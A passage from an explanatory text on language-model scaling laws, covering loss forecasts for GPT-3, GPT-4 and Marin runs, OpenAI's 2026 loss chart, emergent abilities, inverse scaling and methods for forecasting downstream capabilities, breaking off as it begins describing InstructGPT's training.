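*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent adds a forecast error that grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.15}$, while the fitted curve matches the largest small run exactly but has an exponent of −0.16. The forecast of that part of the loss is then about 4.5% too low at 100 times that run's compute and about 9% too low at 10,000 times. Any error in the fitted floor adds to this, and a change in the data or the optimiser can move the whole curve.

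### Forecasts for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Marin

The first large test of the 2020 scaling laws came within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, reports on eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, and adds six tiny ones to its plot of loss against compute. The loss followed the earlier power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with a departure the paper calls "slight (if any)". No clear break had appeared, although GPT-3 was already near the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected one.

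For GPT-3, OpenAI also switched to a partly sparse form of attention, in which some layers compare each token only with its neighbours, and trained on a new mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The trend held despite both changes. But it described only one way of dividing compute between model size and training data, and that way was inefficient by Chinchilla's standards. A run can match the predicted loss even when a different division of the same compute would give a lower one.

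Test text that was not in the training data was already scarce when OpenAI tested GPT-3. OpenAI left out four standard language-modelling tests based on Wikipedia and a one-billion-word test because GPT-3's training data contained all or much of their text. On the Penn Tree Bank, which predates the modern internet, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with the previous best of 35.8.

For GPT-4, OpenAI used text that it could keep out of training, a dataset made from its own internal code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test than the one for GPT-3. The company fitted the equation

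$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to smaller models trained by the same methods, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and *c* is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, using no results from the run itself. That condition matters, because a run's early progress gives a lot away: according to *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), one can generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training. GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the forecast.

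OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is the best evidence that the law held at the frontier of its time, though outsiders can't check much of it. OpenAI announced the forecast after the run and disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, which the chart uses only as a unit for measuring the compute of other models. OpenAI also says it spent much of the project developing training methods that behave predictably at different scales, because extensive tuning isn't feasible on a run that large. The accurate forecast was therefore partly an engineering achievement, and a less careful team with the same compute might have trained a model whose loss fell off the predicted curve.

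*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports this reading. It cites a 2025 survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those fitted to small models unreliable. From its own experiments, it concludes more hopefully that with rigorous tuning the laws appear even in models of a few million parameters, although extrapolating them requires care.

Marin, a research project that trains language models in public, registers its forecasts before the runs finish, so there is no doubt that they came before the results. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained by one recipe, with training compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The group predicted this model's final loss to within 0.2% using runs with 300 times less compute.

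The second forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active at a time, and training again took 10²³ FLOP. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the group registered a forecast loss of 2.252 and the run finished below it, which is a better result for the model but still a forecast error.

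Both of Marin's runs used about a third as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. The runs behind current products are much larger, and the public depends on what companies choose to disclose about them.

### The slowdown reports and GPT-4.5

Critics began to doubt further scaling soon after the laws were published. The GPT-3 paper quotes some who had noticed that doubling a model's size gained only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. They concluded that adding orders of magnitude of hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous best result on LAMBADA by eight points without any examples in its prompt.

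The doubts returned in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long argued for scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

These reports concerned how useful the new models were and included no losses to compare with a forecast. A model can be disappointing and still fit the law. Under the corrected Chinchilla equation, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. People who expected every generation to feel like the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 expected more than the equation predicted.

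OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 and presented it as a step forward in scaling pretraining. But GPT-4.5 answered without a long chain of thought, and OpenAI's reasoning models already did better at mathematics. GPT-5 followed in August. In September, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, because at the time it could gain more from additional post-training on a smaller model.

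If Epoch was right, the slowdown was partly a business decision. A scaling law predicts the loss of a larger run, not whether a company will pay for one. When the largest runs stop growing for a year, it can look from outside as if the law has failed. Checking whether it has requires the losses and the compute, and OpenAI published neither in 2025.

### The supply of text

Another reason to expect trouble was that scaling requires more data as well as more compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, one of 10²⁷ needs 58 trillion, and one of 10²⁸ needs 183 trillion. Companies can keep increasing compute by buying more processors, but that doesn't increase the amount of good text people write.

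A developer that runs short of new text can train on the same text again. The Chinchilla equation can't represent this properly because it treats every token as new. It also predicts that a larger model will always do better on a fixed amount of data, but a real network overfits if it sees a small dataset too many times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for a fixed compute budget, up to four passes through the data gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text throughout. Further passes helped less, and eventually extra compute used on the same text gave no improvement.

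Developers were repeating some text in training well before they ran out of new text. GPT-3 trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over and on one collection of web pages 2.9 times over, but on less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. OpenAI deliberately accepted slight overfitting in exchange for better text. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 of 2026 shows the same pattern. According to the software company Arize, it trained on 30 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as GPT-3. Microsoft had only about 300 billion tokens of cleaned-up mathematical text and used them more than five times, so they supplied over 1.5 trillion tokens, or 5% of the total. It had so much ordinary web text that half of it was never used in training.

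The shortage has so far affected particular kinds of text, above all mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text is almost as useful as new text up to slightly fewer than five passes, and only a small part of the training mixture was repeated five times. A company that wanted to train on 183 trillion tokens would have a much harder problem. It would need methods that the original equations don't cover, such as training on text written by other models or using designs that learn more from each token.

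### The losses OpenAI published in November 2026

Companies meanwhile continued to assert that the laws held. A June 2026 keynote in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) stated that "the scaling laws are holding" and forecast another thousandfold increase in the compute used for frontier models within a few years. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of the loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a dataset from its internal code.

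Pachocki's text gives rounded values for only a few points on the chart. Zvi quotes Microsoft's Suleyman, who then added a value for his company's model on the same test. The last two columns of the table below convert each loss into a perplexity and the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean, *e* raised to minus the loss).

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
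|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range Pachocki expects OpenAI to enter next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

All these losses are far below the floor of 1.82 nats that Epoch fitted to Chinchilla's training text. The two findings are compatible because computer code is more regular than prose and has its own floor.

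The loss was flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as Zvi pointed out, then began to drop with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model had an even lower loss. Pachocki also describes a steep acceleration in 2026. He attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and only in small part to AI systems doing some of the research, though he says they have contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

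Pretraining had therefore not reached its limit in 2024. Raschka, who had argued this the year before, welcomed the chart as the first such confirmation from a company that keeps its methods secret. The flat stretch is harder to interpret. Zvi puts GPT-4.5's loss close to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. If he is right, GPT-4.5, the one much larger base model of the period, predicted text better than the models around it, as the law implies it should. The models on the flat stretch may have been smaller or cheaper ones that OpenAI trained further in other ways.

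### Objections to the series

The most obvious weakness is that the test uses a single private dataset of code. Kaplan and colleagues found that improvement on one kind of text carried over to others, but their models all learned from the same mixture of text, while OpenAI's models learned from different mixtures. Developers now train on far more code than they once did, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something companies still adjust. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if its predictions of text about history or law stay the same. Pachocki similarly says that GPT-2's and GPT-3's loss on code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of what they were trained on. He chose the dataset because OpenAI relies on it most, but a team that judges its designs by one number for years may end up favouring designs that suit that test.

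A change of tokenizer could also have distorted the curve. Zvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, whose vocabulary is about twice the size of GPT-4's. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens and so a higher loss per token. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The flat stretch would then conceal some real progress. This would not explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

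Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Zvi, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. A small test set is less of a problem when comparing models on the same text than when estimating one model's loss on code in general, because a few unusually hard files raise every model's loss. But it does make the result more likely to depend on peculiarities of the test files.

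Microsoft's figure reduces some of these worries. Suleyman says that MAI-2 Base uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, so its 0.819 is directly comparable, and he places it near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because another company trained MAI-2 Base, this similarity makes it less likely that the low losses merely reflect OpenAI models' familiarity with OpenAI's own code. However, the two companies are not fully independent. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

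Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date.

### Reading the fall as a multiple of compute

The chart's most important omission for the scaling law is compute. It plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Trying to work backwards from the loss to compute shows how much information is missing.

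Take a fall from 0.913 to 0.761, two values that round to the 0.91 and 0.76 in Pachocki's text. If the loss follows a pure power law with exponent *p*, the compute must have grown by a factor of

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, this is (0.913 / 0.761)²⁰, or about 38. With a floor *E*, the formula becomes

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/p}.$$

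If the floor is 0.5 and the exponent is 0.15, the result is (0.413 / 0.261) to the power 6.67, or about 21. The two answers are similar only because of the numbers chosen.

| Assumed floor | Assumed exponent | Implied growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | about 38 times |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | about 21 times |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | about 84 times |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | about 310 times |

The published losses don't rule out any of these rows. Pachocki expects to reach 0.68, which implies only that the unknown floor is below that. The exponent of 0.05 comes from web text and models from 2020, and 0.15 is an assumed value in the general range of the Chinchilla fits. OpenAI could replace both with measured values by training a series of models with one recipe and testing them on this code, as it did for GPT-4.

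Even with the correct floor and exponent, the formula would not measure the compute OpenAI actually used, because it assumes that OpenAI trained both models in the same way. Pachocki credits research as well as compute. At most, the formula would give the compute that the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss, which researchers call effective compute.

Better recipes can account for a large part of such a fall. In October 2026, Suleyman told Microsoft employees that the company had used a quarter of the compute to train a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Business Insider report cited in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. This is a company's claim about a rival, and by November he was saying only that the two models were in the same range. If the original claim is true, the fourfold saving in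 compute, at a loss of 0.819, is equivalent to lowering the loss by about 0.06 nats under the first set of assumptions in the table and 0.07 under the second. The whole fall from GPT-4 to 0.76 was 0.15 nats.

Microsoft uses scaling laws to separate the two effects. According to jianyuh's (2026) notes on the company's technical report, Microsoft trains "ladders" of models of increasing size with a constant number of tokens per parameter. It fits a power law with a floor to the ladder for the existing recipe, then checks whether a proposed change to the network still lowers the loss as compute increases.

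A plot of loss against release date combines gains from scaling up one training recipe with gains from switching to a better one. Loss would fall even if companies never increased their compute, as long as their methods kept improving. It could also level off while the scaling law held, if a company spent its money on something other than larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's chart therefore shows that base models became much better at predicting this code in 2026, but not that they improved at the rate a scaling law would have forecast.

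*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the programming-AI company Magic, plots loss on held-out mathematics problems against training compute for runs of a single recipe, the kind of series that OpenAI's chart lacks. In bits per byte, the loss was 0.890 at about 10²¹ FLOP, 0.770 at 10²², 0.647 at 10²³ and 0.587 at 10²⁴. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss, by 0.120, then 0.123, then 0.060. These drops are too irregular to estimate an exponent with much confidence. Magic calculates that its recipe matches the losses of four openly available base models with 15 to 127 times less compute than their developers used. If differences between recipes are that large, they could by themselves produce a fall like the one in OpenAI's chart. Magic has also extended its curve beyond its largest run, so its next model can test the forecast.

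## Why a lower loss does not say which abilities appear

The successful forecasts for GPT-4 and Marin's models were forecasts of loss, but people usually care more about what a model can do, such as write a working program or solve a mathematics problem. Anyone preparing for the next model wants to know which of these tasks it will be able to do.

"Predictable scaling" can mean that the loss is predictable, that a model's average score over many benchmarks is predictable from its loss, or that a particular ability is predictable before any model has it. Researchers have accurately forecast the loss from runs with hundreds or thousands of times less compute. They have also forecast average scores well, but across smaller differences in compute and on tasks they selected for the purpose. Individual abilities have often appeared unexpectedly, and forecasts of them have worked best when smaller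 models could already do the task some of the time.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the trend of the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a plot of score against training compute, the curve stays near random guessing and then rises well above it. Most of the paper's examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern without further training.

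"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) plots models' scores on arithmetic with small numbers, such as adding two three-digit numbers, against training compute. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would have predicted a score near zero for the larger ones, even though the loss of the GPT-3 models fell smoothly over the same range.

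On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when given one solved example, even at their largest sizes. OpenAI suspected that GPT-3's architecture or its next-token training was to blame, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, so the smaller models' failure did not show a limit of the method.

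The size at which an ability appears also depends on how a model is designed and trained. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model scored near chance while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better. The PaLM model was smaller than the other two and used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, though nobody had tested each difference separately.

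### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the loss. If a model's loss on each token of a correct answer is *L*, it gives each of those tokens a probability of about $e^{-L}$. If the answer has *n* tokens, the test gives credit only when all of them are right, and errors are independent of each other, then

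$$\text{score} \approx \left(e^{-L}\right)^{n} = e^{-nL}.$$

The table applies this to an answer of 30 tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.90 to 0.98 lifts the score from about 4% to about 55%. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 3 to 0.6, and nothing abrupt happens inside the model. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, the model in the top row has an 88% chance of getting none right, so it looks unable to do the task.

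Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, scores jumped when only fully correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models got more answers fully right than they would have by guessing.

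They then looked at the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-bench. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. The LaMDA models' outputs were public, so the researchers rescored their multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose. The error of a series of image networks fell smoothly with size, but the networks seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff.

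Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-bench tasks where scores jumped, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They accepted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, but thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because it couldn't be used to predict the scale at which scores would rise.

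### Why the jump still matters

Schaeffer and colleagues make a convincing case that a jump in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. But people who use a model usually need the whole task done. A program with 29 correct tokens out of 30 may not run, and one false step invalidates a proof. If the share of working programs rises from 4% to 55% between two models, the second is useful in a way the first was not, even if per-token accuracy improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to score a task depends on what people want from it. They also write that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea.

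A forecaster also has to know the smooth quantity precisely in advance. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.97 per token and the true value is 0.98, the predicted score on the 30-token task is 40%, while the actual score is 55%. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 don't supply this number. They predict the average loss on a large body of text, but the formula requires the loss on correct answers to one particular task. To measure that, someone must already have thought of the task and written down the answers.

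Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, a problem Schaeffer examined with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The score depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options as well as on how much it gives the right one, so a forecaster has to predict how both change with scale. For example, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 gets the question right if the three wrong options have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrong if they have 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10.

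### Average scores and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, found a way around some of these problems by predicting an average over many tasks. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. As the loss fell, the average error rate followed the curve

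$$\text{error}(L) = \epsilon - k e^{-\gamma L},$$

where $\epsilon$, *k* and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. The formula for all-or-nothing scoring is a special case of this one, with $\epsilon$ and *k* equal to 1 and $\gamma$ equal to the length of the answer. To make a forecast, the researchers first used a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss, then used the curve to turn that loss into an error rate.

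Their largest model took about 20 times as much compute as all the runs used to make the forecast. The table shows how far off the forecasts for that model were for each collection of training text, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Forecast | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
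| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBook QA (science questions) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |

Average scores across tasks were far easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and if scores on several tasks jump at different losses, their average rises gradually. An average is therefore useful for comparing training recipes, but it hides the jumps that someone worried about a particular ability would want to see.

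Gadre and colleagues also selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored ten points above chance. This reduces noise, but it excludes any ability that appears only in larger models. The forecast's error of 0.05% also depended heavily on one model with 1.4 billion parameters, which accounted for most of the compute behind the forecast. Without that model, the error rose to 10.64%. Predicting the loss alone took about a tenth as much compute.

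Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined each of the 46 tasks separately. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple law to fit. On the others, the score fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to tell. Many were well-known tests, so an odd choice of tasks can't explain the irregular cases.

The trend on a task could also change with details of the experiment. On Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell for the models of Gadre and colleagues but improved steadily for another group's models. The two experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the Gadre models showed a trend and the other group's did not, because the other group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

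The 39% figure shouldn't be taken as a general rate, because it comes from one set of fairly small models, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may make more tasks predictable. Still, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws for tasks as much noisier and less reliable than those for loss.

### Whether equal losses mean equal abilities

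Some of the irregularity comes from using compute or model size to predict scores, since two models with the same training compute can have quite different losses. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, even if they differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. All the models used the same text collection, tokenizer and type of network.

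Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks improved only once the loss had fallen below a certain threshold. The threshold remained when they used continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain these cases. They therefore redefined emergent abilities as those that appear only in models with lower losses. Once the threshold for a task is known, a scaling law can estimate how much compute the same training recipe would need to reach it. But finding the threshold requires a model that has already passed it, because the scores of models whose loss is still above it don't show where it is.

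More recent studies agree that loss predicts task scores well as long as the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and cites 2025 work in which it held even when the architecture or the tokenizer changed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching limited training text, at several model sizes, and found that all runs fell on a single curve of task performance against loss.

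That second result is weaker for hard tasks. The small models scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The study therefore measured how well they predicted the text of a correct answer, in bits per byte. A model can assign a correct solution more and more probability long before it can write one, so a smooth curve in this measure doesn't show when the model will start solving problems.

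The correspondence between loss and task performance breaks down when the training text changes. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both collections of mostly web text. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. The order reversed when the researchers compared the same models and answers by loss on code in 100 programming languages instead. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites work from 2023 in which models with identical pretraining losses differed substantially in task performance.

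In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimated how much such choices matter across 92 openly available base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They trained one statistical model to predict benchmark scores from only the number of parameters and training tokens, and another that also used information about each network's design and training text. The extra information lowered the prediction error on every benchmark, by about 3% to 28%.

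| Benchmark | Average error using scale alone | Average error with design and data added |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 9.5 points | 6.9 points |
| HumanEval | 8.1 points | 6.9 points |
| GSM8K | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| MMLU, with five solved examples | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |

The share of code in the training text was among the most informative additions. Models trained on more code did better at programming, but those with more than about 20–25% code tended to do worse on tests of language. Liu and colleagues estimate that 15–25% code balances the two. They checked this by training small, 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed.

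Scale still explains most of what can be predicted here, since the additions removed only a modest part of the remaining error. The study's predictions also stay within the range of existing models, so they can't show how well the method would work for a larger one. But two companies could reach the same loss with different data mixtures and end up with models that are good at different things.

### Tasks that got worse with scale

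On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. TruthfulQA tests whether models truthfully answer questions about which many people hold false beliefs. According to Wei and colleagues, larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat human falsehoods. This fits how pretraining works, because if the training text often answers a question with a popular myth, a model that predicts the text better will also give the myth a higher probability.

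Other models did not follow the same trend. DeepMind's Gopher scored more than 20 percentage points above chance on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA at 280 billion parameters, while smaller Gopher models did no better than guessing. TruthfulQA was built from questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and the multiple-choice format may be easier, so the comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect. Among the 92 models that Liu and colleagues studied, TruthfulQA scores seemed to fall with scale at first and then rise.

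*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. In one submitted task, Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and its outcome and must decide whether the person was right to take it. The correct answer depends on the odds at the time. Someone who pays $100 for a 5% chance of winning $200 has made a bad bet even if they win. Larger models were more likely to judge the decision by its outcome.

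OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed this trend. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already described tasks on which scores fell with scale and then recovered. One possible reason is that a medium-sized model can pick up a misleading pattern, such as "a good outcome means a good decision", but can't work out why it is wrong. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so its result doesn't show at what scale the trend reversed.

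A forecaster using only the smaller models' scores would have been wrong about Word in Context, where those scores were flat, and about Hindsight Neglect, where they fell as the models grew. Both trends were real, but each ended at a scale nobody had identified beforehand.

### Forecasting an ability from models that barely have it

OpenAI did forecast one ability of GPT-4 in advance, for a limited set of problems. HumanEval contains 164 programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate,

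$$-\,\text{average of}\,\log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k},$$

where *C* is training compute and $\alpha$ and *k* are positive constants. The logarithm makes improvements in weak models visible, such as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. The company registered its predictions before training ended, using only information available before it began.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance was very accurate on the problems it showed. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and charted the result for the third-easiest group. The method works only when several smaller models solve a problem at least occasionally, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and zero has no logarithm. The result therefore shows that OpenAI could predict how much better GPT-4 would be at something its smaller models could already sometimes do. The 15 hardest problems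 would have been a better test of whether anyone can foresee an ability that smaller models lack.

Several groups returned to this problem in 2026. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of openly available models to predict future accuracy from past accuracy and the losses on individual tokens. It uses a network instead of one formula for every task because some scores improve, others level off and others decline. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. Even with an average error this low, the network could have missed a jump on one of the tasks.

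*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* instead looks for a separate smooth measure for each task. It uses measurements from the first 80,000 steps of training to forecast accuracy after 1.4 million steps, which take about 18 times as much compute. The measures are specific to each task because the general loss can stop being informative about a task while the model is still improving at it.

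van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal most directly with models that score near zero. They make a benchmark easier by giving the model part of a worked solution. In one version, they show the beginning of the solution and cut off the rest. In another, they show the whole solution with some of its words hidden. A further version lets a stronger model influence each token as the weaker one writes its answer. The researchers can adjust the amount of help gradually, and with enough of it even small models solve some problems.

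In its simplest form, their equation is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 \log C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}},$$

where *C* is training compute, *H* is the amount of help and the $\beta$ values are fitted constants. The full version adds a lower and an upper limit on accuracy. More help and more compute both move a model up the same S-shaped curve, so a small model with a large hint tells the researchers something about a large model with no hint. To forecast the larger model's score on the original benchmark, they set *H* to zero.

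They tried this on Marin's Delphi models and GSM8K. Without hints, scores stayed near the minimum until about 10²² FLOP. With half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7%. They then used the version with a stronger model's help, and only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, to forecast the accuracy of the 10²³ FLOP model. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12. Across several model families, and with two harder benchmarks included, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

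This is the best evidence so far that an ability can be forecast from models that appear to lack it, but it is a weaker test than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 because the large models already existed. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the form of their equation after plotting results that included those models, then left those models out when fitting it. Their main results also exclude benchmarks on which every model in a family scored above zero without help, where a standard law would have had more usable data.

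The method also needs a benchmark with worked solutions. A safety team could use the method to estimate when models will be able to do a dangerous task that the team has already identified, but not to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

In OpenAI's November 2026 post, Pachocki associates GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation, GPT-4 with useful chains of thought, and OpenAI models whose loss is below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He writes that "it was not at all clear a priori that these capabilities would appear" at those losses. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss, but it learned what that loss meant for reasoning only once it had the model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as the loss continues to fall, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

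## Instruction tuning and human feedback: large gains for little compute

A company can change how its language model responds to users without pretraining a new one. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three requests for other stories. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 with some further training, wrote a story about the frog.

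Two methods account for the difference. Instruction tuning continues training on requests paired with good responses, still by next-token prediction. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) built such data from 62 existing datasets of language tasks, using ten templates for each, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgments of the model's answers to train a second network to score answers. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

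### InstructGPT's three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined the two methods at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test. In the first step, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they made up themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these answers for 16 passes.

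For the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The rankings trained a reward model, a GPT-3 network with 6 billion parameters that outputs a single number for an answer instead of next-token probabilities. If two answers have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model's estimate of how often people prefer A is

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

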